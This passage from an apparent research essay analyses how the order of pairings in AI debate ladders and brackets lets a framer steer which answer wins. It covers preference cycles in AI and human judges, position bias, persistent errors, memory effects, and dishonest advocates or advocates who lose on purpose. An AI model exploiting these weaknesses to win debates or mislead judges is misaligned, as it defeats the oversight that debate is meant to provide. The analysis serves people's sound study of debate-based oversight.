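A panel might try to limit the framer's power by requiring more than a simple majority. In *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation*, Barberà and Gerber (2017) worked out what happens for every possible quota, the number of votes an earlier option needs to prevail over what comes later. If it falls short, the later option prevails. The voters in their model vote with the final outcome in mind, so the results do not apply directly to judges who decide each debate on its merits.

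Under these assumptions, the order makes no difference when some option reaches the quota against every rival and no rival reaches the quota against it. Raising the quota makes the first condition harder to meet and the second easier. Whenever the order is irrelevant under some other quota, it is also irrelevant under simple majority.

When the order matters, no single quota is always best at limiting the framer. In one of Barberà and Gerber's examples, two voters rank three options Z, Y, X, two rank them Y, X, Z, and one ranks them X, Z, Y. With a quota of three out of five, a framer can make any of the options win a ladder. X cannot win with a quota of four, but it can again with a quota of five. Unanimity is the worst choice for a ladder, since any option that can win under some other quota can also win under unanimity. Accept or reject is no safer, because any option that can win a ladder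 can also win under accept or reject at the same quota.

Unanimity can also backfire when judges decide each debate on its merits. Suppose the current leader in the four-answer example beats a newcomer only if all three judges prefer the leader. The judges agree only that B is better than D, so every newcomer wins except D when it meets B. Swapping the first two answers can now change the result of their debate, so there are 24 orders to consider. A wins in six of them, B in eight, C in six and D in four. D's share doubles from one in twelve to one in six, and the framer can make any answer win by putting it last, except that D loses if it comes straight after B.

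The result changes if the newcomer needs all three votes to replace the leader. The first answer on the list then wins, unless it is D, which B replaces when the two are paired. A and C each win in six orders, B wins in twelve, and D never wins.

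## How often the verdicts of judges form cycles

The order of pairings in a ladder or bracket can change the winner only if the verdicts contain a cycle, and only experiments can show how often judges produce one. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which AI judges read two finished texts and pick the better one. No one argues for either text, and the texts do not respond to each other, so verdicts in debates could be more or less consistent than in these experiments.

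Researchers usually count cycles among triples, or sets of three answers. If there are no ties, the three verdicts in a triple have eight possible combinations, two of which are cycles. A judge who tossed a coin for every verdict would therefore produce a cycle in about a quarter of triples.

### Four sources of cycles

A panel can produce a cycle because its members disagree. If three judges each rank three answers at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings give a cycle, or about 5.6%. Cycles are more likely when there are more answers. In simulations with 25 voters who rank at random, there is no Condorcet winner about 17% of the time with four candidates and 48% with ten. Judges who have heard the same debate will usually agree much more than random voters, which makes cycles rarer.

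A single judge who weighs several criteria can produce a cycle, as with the flood schemes. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for such cycles in published test results for AI models, with no judge or debate involved. It compared the models by majority over three measures at a time, including accuracy, running time and length of output, and found widespread cycles when it combined measures of accuracy and efficiency. But it counted an exam subject as cyclic if any three measures gave a cycle among any three models. Someone who can choose the criteria can therefore find cycles easily, but a typical comparison may not contain one.

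An argument may also work against one rival but not another. Suppose a judge wants to know what caused a power cut. The advocate for a storm can refute the faulty switch explanation with a log that shows the switch working normally. An advocate for a cyberattack cannot use the same log, because the attackers could have altered it. If each explanation has a weakness that only one of its rivals can exploit, the verdicts can form a cycle. Experiments that compare finished texts will mostly miss this source of cycles, because neither text is written to rebut the other.

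The last source of cycles is random inconsistency. *On the Likelihood of Cyclic Comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2011) models a person who draws one random sample of each option for every comparison and picks the option with the better sample. In a debate, the sample could be an advocate's performance on the day. The paper proves that the probability of a cycle in this model is at most 8/27, or about 30%.

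These sources are hard to tell apart from the verdicts alone. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a language model can behave like a panel, with each choice following one of several consistent rankings. Pooling choices that followed different rankings can then produce a cycle, so the judge would look inconsistent even though it followed a coherent ranking every time.

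### Xu and colleagues' measurements

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed measurement in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used existing AI responses to a varied set of instructions, from information searches to coding problems. For each instruction, either GPT-4-Turbo or the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo compared the responses of three models two at a time, without any debate. The judge saw each pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the probability it gave to preferring one response over the other. They treated an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

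When ties are possible, three comparisons can come out in 27 ways. Fourteen of these violate transitivity, but only two are cycles. The other twelve each include at least one tie. For example, A may tie with B and B with C, while A beats C. The debate system's rule for breaking ties determines what a framer could do with such a triple. Xu and colleagues also repeated the count without the tie band, which meant that nearly every remaining violation was a true cycle.

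| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well ahead of B, B well ahead of C | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| A well ahead of B, B close to C | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| A close to B, B well ahead of C | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All three close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

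Ties therefore account for most of the often-quoted rates of 4% to 8% for the stronger judge and 21% to 23% for the weaker one. GPT-4-Turbo produced true cycles on fewer than 3% of instructions. The rate was more than ten times as high for three closely matched models as for three that were far apart. Each row of the table is based on one trio of models, but the same pattern appeared across every possible trio from a set of 20 models.

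GPT-3.5-Turbo produced no more true cycles than the stronger judge, but only because its preferences were biased. On over 96% of instructions, at least one of its three preferences changed when the two responses swapped places. Averaging the two orders then left that preference close to 50%, which counts as a tie. Xu and colleagues suspect that its remaining preferences came from other fixed biases, such as a liking for longer responses. A judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle, so no framer can exploit the order of its debates, but its verdicts are poor evidence of which answer is better.

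Position bias also caused most of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles. The judge produced 23 cycles when comparing the three closely matched models, but only one came from the 217 instructions on which all three preferences stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. Because a few violations remained even on such instructions, the researchers conclude that position bias is not the only cause and that the judge may be applying conflicting criteria.

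When GPT-4-Turbo was asked to reason before choosing, more of its preferences stayed the same after the swap, but the number of cycles without the tie band rose from 23 to 47. Giving it a checklist of criteria instead left the number at 23. The increase with reasoning is a bad sign for debate, which relies on the judge to think the arguments through, although reasoning alone about two finished texts is a different task from following a debate.

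When the researchers averaged the judge's preferences over all the instructions, no three of the 20 models formed a cycle. When they used only one judgment per pair, in a random order, they found one cycle, with Qwen1.5-72B ahead of Yi-34B, Yi-34B ahead of Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus ahead of Qwen1.5-72B. Averaging makes rankings of AI models more reliable, and the paper recommends round robins for that purpose. It helps less when someone has a single question, because they can repeat the debates but have no other questions to average over.

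### Newer AI judges

Both of those judges are now very old, and most judges in later studies are either small models or well behind the best models of late 2026. These studies still find cycles, but their percentages are hard to compare. *TrustJudge* (2025), for instance, counts a set of answers as inconsistent if A ties with B and B with C but A does not tie with C. Intransitivity does seem to be more common with smaller models and on complex or subjective tasks. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) reports that studies of AI judges that rank search results have linked it to both.

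Even when few triples of answers form cycles, many lists of answers can contain at least one. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four AI models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents, without debate. When the models judged coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cycles. But eight summaries contain 56 triples, and between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. When Llama 3.1 70B judged fluency, two-thirds of the documents had at least one.

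The document with the most cycles had 17 among its 56 triples, more than the 14 that coin tosses would give on average. That many cycles rules out a Condorcet winner, because a summary that beats all the others cannot belong to a cycle, and the other seven can form at most 14 cyclic triples.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found the same contrast between triples and lists in Llama 4. The model chose between situations that each violated one of seven moral principles, such as authority. Its choices were fully transitive in only one of eight tests on the more severe violations, but in each of the other seven, just one or two of the 35 possible triples contained a cycle. For one group of situations, its choices formed a consistent ranking when the situations appeared in one order and a cycle when they appeared in the other.

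### Cycles in longer lists

Anyone who has a verdict for every pair can count the cyclic triples from the number of wins alone. If there are n answers and answer i wins sᵢ debates, the number is

C(n, 3) − Σ C(sᵢ, 2)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The second term counts the transitive triples, since each has exactly one answer that beats the other two. In the earlier example with four answers, A and B had two wins each while C and D had one. The formula gives 4 − 2 = 2 cyclic triples, the most that four answers can have.

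Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, used this count to study how cycles change as lists grow. In a standard model of a noisy judge, every item has a true score, and the judge rapidly becomes less likely to prefer the lower-scoring item as the gap in scores widens. If the scores are evenly spaced, almost all cycles occur among items with close scores. The number of cycles grows in proportion to the number of items, n, while the number of triples grows as n³, so the share of triples that are cyclic shrinks towards zero.

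The researchers then had three small open models compare pairs of households in need of housing and pairs of patients in an emergency department, without advocates. The share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as the number of cases grew, which suggests that the cycles were not limited to cases ranked close together. At a constant rate of 1%, a list of ten answers would contain about one cyclic triple and a list of 20 about 11.

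A judge whose verdicts form few cycles may still rank the answers differently when it repeats the procedure. Llama was the most consistent of the three models within a single set of comparisons, but Qwen produced the most similar rankings when the researchers ran the whole procedure again.

### Preferences as tournament graphs

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew a graph for each question, with a point for every answer and an arrow for every preference. If the judge's choice changed when two answers swapped places, they counted a tie and drew arrows both ways. They then looked for groups of three or more answers in which a path of arrows leads from any member to any other, excluding groups made up entirely of ties. If there are no ties, the group at the top of the graph is the top cycle.

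For Qwen2.5-Max, about 68% of the answers belonged to one of these groups. The share of its preferences that were wrong could be much smaller, because one odd verdict can put many answers in a group. If a judge ranks seven answers perfectly, except that the last beats the first, all seven belong to one group, although only five of the 35 triples are cycles. Ties raise the figure further. The figure is still more relevant to a framer than a count of triples, because one odd verdict can let the framer make any of the seven answers win. But the 68% also includes groups further down the ranking, which a framer cannot use.

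Yu and colleagues trace some of the problem to training data. They trained a smaller model on Qwen2.5-Max's preferences, and an average of 64% of answers fell into these groups. When they removed the preferences that caused the contradictions, roughly a fifth of the data, the figure fell to about 51%. Removing the same amount at random made little difference. Better training data can evidently make an AI judge more consistent, though it didn't eliminate the contradictions here.

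### How people compare arguments

The human evidence closest to debate comes from people judging which of two arguments is more convincing. Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, collected short arguments from debate websites on 32 topics, such as whether physical education should be compulsory. Each topic covered only one side of a question. Five online workers compared each of 16,927 pairs of arguments and were told not to judge whether the position was true.

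The researchers set aside pairs that the workers found equally convincing. They then added the others to a graph one at a time, skipping any that would complete a cycle. When they started with the most reliable judgments, they skipped an average of 35 out of about 400 pairs per topic, or about 9%. When they started with the least reliable, they skipped 60. They concluded that "more convincing than" behaves like a strict ranking once ties are excluded. It is close to one, but they also had to exclude the pairs that would have completed cycles.

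In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) found that 96.2% of 892 triples of arguments were transitive. About 16 people judged each pair, and the researchers chose only pairs of arguments that had already received clearly different quality scores. The remaining 3.8% is therefore a low estimate of how often cycles would occur with closely matched arguments or a single judge.

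People are also inconsistent when they judge ties. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) reports that over 90% of triples were transitive when crowd workers had to prefer one of two documents. When workers could also call two documents equal, and A tied with B and B with C, A tied with C only about 32% of the time. This can happen because two differences that are each too small to notice add up to a noticeable difference between A and C.

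All these people compared texts that were not written to rebut each other, and in the two studies of arguments, both texts in each pair supported the same side. Habernal and Gurevych avoided opposing arguments so that the workers' own opinions would affect their judgments less. In an AI debate the advocates take opposing sides, so the judge's own opinions can affect the verdict more.

### Can one person's preferences cycle?

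*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) reported that some people's choices between specially constructed gambles cycle in a predictable way. A cycle could arise, for example, among a 30% chance of $5.00, a 34% chance of $4.75 and a 38% chance of $4.50. A person who ignores differences in probability of less than five percentage points, and then takes the larger prize, will prefer the first gamble to the second and the second to the third. But the first and third differ by eight points, which is too much to ignore, so the person picks the third for its higher chance of winning.

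Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, explain that the finding stayed controversial because Tversky's statistics did not allow each participant to have a different true ranking. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, re-examined his data and those of more than 20 other studies, and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals was lacking. Someone who chooses inconsistently may have a transitive ranking on each occasion, but not always the same one.

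A framer can gain from choosing the order of debates even if the judge never holds a cyclic preference. Suppose the judge's ranking is drawn afresh before each debate, with ABC, BCA and CAB equally likely. The judge then prefers A to B two times out of three, B to C two times out of three, and C to A two times out of three. C wins a ladder with probability 5/9 if it enters last, but only 2/9 if it starts in the first debate. Putting C last therefore more than doubles its chances.

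### Cycles in elections

Elections show how often a large group's preferences cycle. A summary of 37 studies found 25 cycles in 265 elections, or 9.4%, but this rate may be too high because researchers are more likely to write about an election that has a cycle. In 883 three-candidate contests drawn from the ballots of real elections, with between 350 and 1,957 voters each, the rate was 0.7%. A database of 189 American elections with ranked ballots contains one cycle, in a 2021 race for the Minneapolis city council.

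Cycles are more common in smaller groups. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, found them in 17% of polls with at least ten votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300. A panel that judges AI debates will probably be closer to ten people than to 300, so the low rates found in public elections may not apply to it.

### Why rare cycles are not necessarily harmless

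Most cycles do not help the framer, which is one reason to think a framer has little power if only one triple in a hundred is a cycle. If a list of eight answers contains exactly one cyclic triple, those three answers must be adjacent in an otherwise perfect ranking. They can fill places one to three, two to four, and so on down to six to eight. Only the first of these six positions is at the top, and in the other five a Condorcet winner wins whatever the order of pairings.

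In Gupta and Kumar's results, Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest rate of cycles on coherence, at 0.8% of triples, but a third of its documents had at least one. As a rough estimate, if each of those documents had a single cycle, equally likely to be in any of the six positions, about 6% of all documents would have no Condorcet winner. That is far fewer than a third, but about seven times the rate per triple. With only three answers, any cycle leaves no Condorcet winner.

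Cycles are also most common among answers of similar quality, which is where people are most likely to want a debate, since they don't need one to reject an obviously bad answer. A strong model that writes eight candidates may produce several that are similarly good. At the rate Xu and colleagues measured for three closely matched models, a list of eight would contain an average of 1.6 cyclic triples, compared with about one in every seven lists at the rate for models that were far apart.

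On questions of fact, it matters which answer wins even when the judge finds the leading answers almost equally convincing, because one may be correct and the other false. It may hardly matter when the choice is between holidays. A framer would want to choose the order when a well-argued false answer is nearly as convincing as the correct one.

Averages describe typical lists, but a framer can create or look for an atypical one. A framer who writes the list can add a decoy that creates a cycle at the top. Even without a decoy, a framer who handles many questions can run the debates privately and interfere only where the order changes the winner. If the order mattered for one question in a hundred, the framer of a service that answered a million questions a day could pick a different winner for 10,000 of them.

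## Why order can matter without a cycle: mistakes and memory

Order can matter even when the judge leans towards the true answer in every pairing and has no cyclic leanings. Judges sometimes make mistakes, and the order determines how many debates the true answer has to win. Judges also remember what they have heard, so an early debate can affect a later verdict. The results on cycles assume that the same answer wins every time two given answers meet, which excludes both possibilities. Lehtinen, of the University of Helsinki, notes that voting theorists commonly link path-dependence to cycles, but that it can occur without cyclic preferences.

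### Fewer debates, fewer chances to lose

Suppose that one of n answers is true and that it wins each of its debates with probability p, independently of the others. On a ladder, an answer that enters in place k, where k is at least 2, has n − k + 1 debates to win. It therefore survives with probability

pⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹

The answer in first place has n − 1 debates to win, the same as the answer in second place.

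With eight answers and p = 0.8, a true answer that enters first must win seven debates, so it survives with probability 0.8⁷, or 0.21. If it enters last, it must win only one, and its chance of surviving is 0.80. In a random order its chance is 0.42, the average over the eight places. In a bracket it must win three debates wherever it starts, so its chance is 0.51.

| Chance of winning each debate | First on the ladder | Random place on the ladder | Bracket | Last on the ladder |
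|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

In the top row the judge tosses a coin, so it has no preferences, yet the last answer on the ladder wins half the time and the first wins one time in 128.

The other rows cover a realistic range. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, where AI verifiers compare solutions without a debate, the correct solution won between 78% and 92% of its matches against incorrect ones. The single human judges that Carro and colleagues tested were right 57.6% of the time after a debate, which is close to the row for 0.6. At that level, a true answer that enters first is much less likely to win than if the winner were picked at random from the eight answers.

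The gap widens with longer lists. With 64 answers and p = 0.8, the true answer still wins the ladder with probability 0.80 if it is placed last, but its chance falls to 0.06 if its place is random and to less than one in a million if it is placed first. In a bracket, it wins with probability 0.26.

With accept or reject, the advantage goes to answers early in the list instead. Suppose the judge rules on each of eight answers separately and is right 80% of the time, whether the answer is true or false. A true answer at the front of the list wins with probability 0.80. At the back, it wins only if the judge rejects all seven false answers before it, which has probability 0.21.

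### Helping a false answer without knowing the verdicts

A framer who wants to exploit a cycle has to know or guess how particular debates would end. But when debates are subject to random mistakes, a framer can gain a lot just by choosing an answer's place in the order.

In this example there are again eight answers with p = 0.8, any two false answers are evenly matched, and the framer's favourite is false. If the favourite enters a ladder first and the true answer enters last, the favourite has to beat six other false answers and then the true one, so its chance of winning is 0.3%. If the two swap places, its chance rises to 42%, because the true answer has to win six debates before it meets the favourite and does so only 26% of the time. Otherwise the favourite faces another false answer in the final debate and has an even chance of winning. A random order would give the favourite about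 an 8% chance.

In a bracket, this framer gains almost nothing by choosing the order. The favourite has a 5% to 8% chance of winning wherever it starts, and the true answer's chance stays at 51%.

If we fixed the judge's verdicts on all 28 pairs in advance, two orders could produce different winners only if those verdicts contained a cycle. Random mistakes often create one, and the framer can benefit from putting the favourite last without knowing that the cycle exists.

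### When a knockout becomes reliable

Repeating each debate and taking the majority verdict reduces random mistakes. If a judge is right 80% of the time and the repeats are independent, the majority of nine verdicts is right 98% of the time. The true answer then survives a ladder of eight with probability 0.87 if it comes first in the order and 0.98 if it comes last, and it survives a bracket with probability 0.94. Order still matters, but much less. This takes 63 debates instead of seven.

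*Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for brackets. In the paper's procedure, an AI model writes N solutions to a problem, which are paired at random. A model then compares each pair K times, without a debate, and the solution that wins more comparisons advances.

The theorem has two main conditions. The model must write a correct solution with some probability g greater than zero. And for every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect solution, a single comparison must favour the correct one with probability at least c, where c is greater than one half. The comparisons must also be independent. The chance that the bracket ends with an incorrect solution is then at most

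(1 − g)ᴺ + ⌈log₂ N⌉ · exp(−2K(c − ½)²)

The first term is the chance that none of the N solutions is correct, which shrinks as more solutions are written. The second comes from following a correct solution through the bracket. If two correct solutions meet, a correct one advances whatever the verdict, so only matches against incorrect solutions carry any risk. There is at most one such match in each of the ⌈log₂ N⌉ rounds, and the exponential limits the chance that most of the K comparisons go wrong. This second term shrinks with more comparisons and does not depend on who meets whom, so a framer who cannot foresee the mistakes cannot push the risk above this limit.

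The limit is conservative. With eight solutions, nine comparisons per match and c = 0.8, the second term is 0.59, while the actual risk for a lone correct solution is about 0.06.

Chen and colleagues also proved that the bracket becomes reliable if N grows while K stays fixed. Suppose each solution entering a round is correct with probability q, and the majority of the K comparisons is right with probability m. Two correct solutions meet with probability q², and a correct one meets an incorrect one with probability 2q(1 − q). After the round, the probability that a surviving solution is correct is

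q² + 2q(1 − q)m

This is higher than q whenever m is above one half and q is strictly between 0 and 1. If 20% of solutions are correct at the start and m is 0.8, the figure rises to 30% after one round and 42% after two. A bracket of eight solutions, which takes three rounds, succeeds 57% of the time, and a bracket of 64, which takes six, succeeds 92% of the time.

Debates between different answers do not get this benefit. On average, about 13 of those 64 solutions are correct, and the bracket succeeds if any of them wins. A list of 64 different answers contains the true one only once, and with the same judge that answer wins the bracket 26% of the time. Extra candidates help if many of them are correct, but extra false answers only add to the debates the true answer must win.

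When several solutions are correct, their starting places can affect the chance that one of them wins, even in a bracket. Suppose that four of eight solutions are correct and that the judge is right 80% of the time. If each correct solution starts against an incorrect one, a correct solution wins the bracket 95% of the time. If a framer puts all four correct solutions in the same half, the final always pits a correct solution against an incorrect one, so the chance falls to 80%.

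The experiments by Chen and colleagues fit the theory fairly well. They combined two open models and tested them on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy rose from 45% to 55% as the number of solutions grew to 64. The researchers then ran the procedure again on only the questions that appeared to meet the theorem's conditions, and accuracy rose from 55% to 80%. On many of the remaining questions, the models either wrote no correct solution or tended to prefer an incorrect one, which are cases the theorem does not cover.

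### Mistakes that repeat

The requirement that the judge be better than chance on every pair is hard to meet. Suppose one false answer rests on a fallacy that fools the judge six times in ten. Repeating the debate then makes the outcome more predictable, but it also lowers the true answer's chance of beating this rival, from 40% in a single debate to 27% when the majority of nine debates decides.

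*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes the same problem in systems that answer a question many times and return the most common answer. It explains that if a model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples only strengthen the wrong majority.

In the extreme case, a judge makes the same mistake every time it compares a given pair, which computer scientists call a persistent error. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) studies how to sort items when repeating a comparison always gives the same result, right or wrong. It also allows for an adversary, much like a framer, who sees the true order and every faulty comparison before choosing the order in which the items arrive.

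Persistent errors leave the survival figures in the table unchanged, because two answers meet at most once on a ladder or in a bracket. But they make repeating a debate useless, and they help a framer who can run debates in private. If the judge has a 20% chance of being permanently wrong about each pair, the true answer beats all seven rivals only 21% of the time. In the other 79% of cases, a framer can find a rival that beats the true answer and pair the two in the first round. This lowers the true answer's overall chance of winning a bracket from 51% to 21%.

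Real judges make both kinds of error. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had AI judges rate each text three times, and the majority rating matched human judgments better than a single run did on average, so some of the error was random. Removing the randomness from the models' output made the ratings repeatable but less accurate.

Using a different AI model for each repeat helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose between pairs of responses, without debate, and measured how often the judges were wrong about the same pairs. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, the paper counts them as equivalent to

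n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges built from five open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were worth only 1.4 independent judges, and they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

These equivalents measure how much information a panel adds and do not predict how accurate its majority will be. On the main set of comparisons, the majority of the three strong models was right 93% of the time, slightly more often than the average member. On a second set, about safety, it was right 68% of the time, while its members averaged 71%. *SLMJury* (2026), which tested smaller models, also found that the best of ten three-judge panels was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best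 single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

Letting judges discuss their verdicts can make them more biased by the order of the responses. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one AI model judge two responses and a second model criticise its verdict, with no advocates for the responses. Before the discussion, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict on 79% of pairs in one test set when the responses swapped places. After one round of criticism from another copy of itself, this fell to 67%. In most of the model pairings tested, further rounds did not bring the bias back to its original level.

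A repeated debate differs from a repeated comparison because the advocates can say something new. The advocate for the true answer may miss a rival's fallacy in one debate and expose it in the next. But an opponent who finds an argument that fools the judge can reuse it in every debate. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and co-authors showing that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest advocates win. More varied panels of judges may reduce that risk.

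### What a judge carries from one debate to the next

The calculations above assume that earlier debates don't affect later ones. But a person who judges a whole ladder remembers the earlier arguments and verdicts, and gets somewhat tired.

In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a model of how people revise a belief as evidence arrives one piece at a time. *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, by Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, explains that people in this model start from their current belief and adjust it after each new item. The same piece of contrary evidence reduces a strong belief more than a weak one.

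Suppose, for example, that a judge is 50% confident in an answer. A good argument for the answer closes 40% of the gap between the judge's confidence and certainty, and a good argument against it removes 40% of the judge's confidence. If the favourable argument comes first, confidence rises to 70% and then falls to 42%. If it comes second, confidence falls to 30% and then rises to 58%. The judge hears the same two arguments in both cases but ends up leaning towards the side that spoke last.

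Psychologists call this a recency effect. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found it in experiments with conflicting evidence, and it was larger when the pieces of evidence were further apart in value. Training participants to understand the task did not remove it. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) explains that the model predicts no order effect when all the evidence points the same way. AI debates are designed to produce conflicting evidence, so they are the kind of case where the model predicts that order will matter.

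AI models can show something similar. *When Order Matters* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI agents read viewpoints in different orders before updating their answers. Later viewpoints had more influence on the outcome.

It's hard to say whether memory would help or hurt the reigning answer on a ladder. By the last debate, the judge may have heard several opponents attack that answer and only one attack the newcomer. But the judge has also already chosen the reigning answer, perhaps several times, and may be reluctant to change that decision. A tired judge might also stay with the familiar answer to avoid weighing a new one.

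Entering late would still be an advantage even with a strong bias toward the reigning answer. Suppose that eight answers are equally convincing, but the reigning answer wins 60% of its debates because it is reigning. The answer that enters last wins the ladder 40% of the time, while each of the two in the opening debate wins about 2% of the time. The reigning answer would have to win about 83% of its debates for starting first to be as good as entering last.

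### Earlier decisions that constrain later ones

A judge may also carry over a conclusion from an earlier debate and treat it as settled. In the power-cut example, suppose a judge who heard each debate afresh would choose the storm over the faulty switch because of the log, and the storm over the cyberattack because of the weather that day.

If the storm faces the switch first and the cyberattack last, it wins both debates. If the cyberattack comes before the switch, its advocate argues that intruders had access to the station's records. The storm still wins that debate because of the weather, but the judge no longer trusts the records. When the storm's advocate produces the log in the next debate, the judge dismisses it, and the faulty switch wins even though the storm is a Condorcet winner based on fresh verdicts.

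*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2004) uses formal logic to analyse decisions of this kind. In the model, a person or group considers a series of connected statements one at a time, and earlier decisions constrain later ones. An earlier version of the paper calls this "priority-to-the-past". If the statements already accepted settle the next one, the person or group decides accordingly, even if they would otherwise have decided differently.

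For instance, the judge in the power-cut case may be inclined to accept three statements:

- Intruders had access to the station's records.
- Nobody should trust records to which intruders had access.
- The log, which is one of those records, is trustworthy.

They cannot all be true. If the log comes up first, the judge accepts it and must later reject one of the other two. If it comes up last, the judge must reject it. List proves that this strong kind of path-dependence, in which the order can reverse a decision, occurs exactly when the initial inclinations are inconsistent. A weaker kind occurs when they are consistent but the judge has not drawn every conclusion that follows from them. A judge with no initial opinion of the log would leave it undecided if it came up first but would have to reject it if it came up last.

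A panel can be inconsistent even if each member is consistent. Suppose the first judge accepts both statements about intruders and so distrusts the log. The second thinks the intruders had access but that the records are still reliable, and the third thinks they never had access, so both trust the log. Each statement about intruders then has two votes out of three, and so does the view that the log can be trusted, although the three contradict each other. List shows that under some general conditions groups cannot avoid path-dependence, and that path-dependence lets whoever sets the agenda manipulate them.

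In *Framing as Path Dependence*, Gold and List (2004) apply the model to a single person who considers several background statements along with the one to be decided. They use it to explain why people's answers to a question can depend on how it is presented. Someone who orders debates can influence the judge in a similar way, because the early debates determine which background statements the judge has accepted by the time the favourite enters a debate.

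### Looking for carry-over in AI debates

Some experiments have had the same people judge several AI debates. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to decide whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. They first had sessions with a single AI adviser, which argued for an assigned side. The researchers then chose 51 of them to judge debates between two copies of GPT-4o.

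Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over the 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over the 448 sessions with one adviser. But the 51 judges heard an average of 8.8 debates each, all on related claims and all after the adviser sessions. They could have picked up facts, learned how the AI argues or become tired. The researchers had also selected them for thoughtful engagement and well-explained reasoning in the adviser sessions. So practice and selection may account for part of debate's advantage.

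The paper's statistical models allow for differences between participants but have no term for how many debates a person had already judged, so the results neither demonstrate carry-over nor rule it out. To avoid carry-over, Carro and colleagues gave each person only one debate.

A literature search in December 2026 found no experiment that varies the order of pairings in AI debates over three or more answers. The closest result comes from the aspect-wise tournaments, which involve no debate. Redrawing their bracket at random changed accuracy by only about one to four percentage points.

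Other studies look at speaking order rather than the order of pairings. *When Order Matters* examines who speaks first in a discussion among several AI agents. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, the agents' early statements leaned towards the side that spoke first, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) runs a tournament of AI debates, but it ranks the debaters, not the answers they defend.

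The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could take questions with eight candidate answers, one of them true, and run each ladder twice, with the true answer first and then last. One judge would hear the whole ladder for half of the questions, and a new judge would hear each debate for the rest. Any effect of order with new judges must come from mistakes or cycles, and a different effect with a single judge would suggest that memory matters. If judges are right about 80% of the time, the survival formula predicts that the true answer will win 59 percentage points more often when it goes last than when it goes first. A few dozen questions would be enough to detect a gap that large.

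Designers can avoid carry-over in AI judges by starting a new copy for each debate and showing it only the current transcript, though the copies would still share the same persistent errors. Using a new person to judge each debate means recruiting seven people for a list of eight answers, and it isn't possible when the judge is a user who wants to settle a question personally.

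## Judges who look ahead and advocates who lose on purpose

If judges or advocates look ahead, future debates can influence a verdict, just as remembered ones can. A judge who knows the agenda might vote against the more convincing answer because that answer would later lose to a worse one. An advocate who has no chance of winning might deliberately lose to an ally. Both kinds of planning change which answers a framer can make win.

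### Working backwards from the last debate

In his 1969 book *Theory of Voting*, Robin Farquharson analysed voters who look ahead. As Miller explains, these voters reason backwards. In the last debate, nobody gains by voting against their own ranking, because no other debate follows. Judges who know which answer the majority prefers in each pair can therefore predict the winner of every possible last debate. They then know which final winner each verdict in the second-to-last debate would lead to, and can work back to the first debate in the same way.

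In the four-answer example, judge 1 ranks the answers A, B, D, C, judge 2 ranks them B, D, C, A, and judge 3 ranks them C, A, B, D. The ladder B, A, C, D ended with D when the judges decided each debate on its merits. If they look ahead, they reason as follows:

- **Last debate.** The surviving answer meets D. A or B would beat D, but C would lose to it.
- **Second debate.** If A meets C, a vote for A makes A the final answer, while a vote for C leads to D. Judges 1 and 3 prefer A to D, so A wins. If B meets C instead, the real choice is between B and D, and all three judges prefer B.
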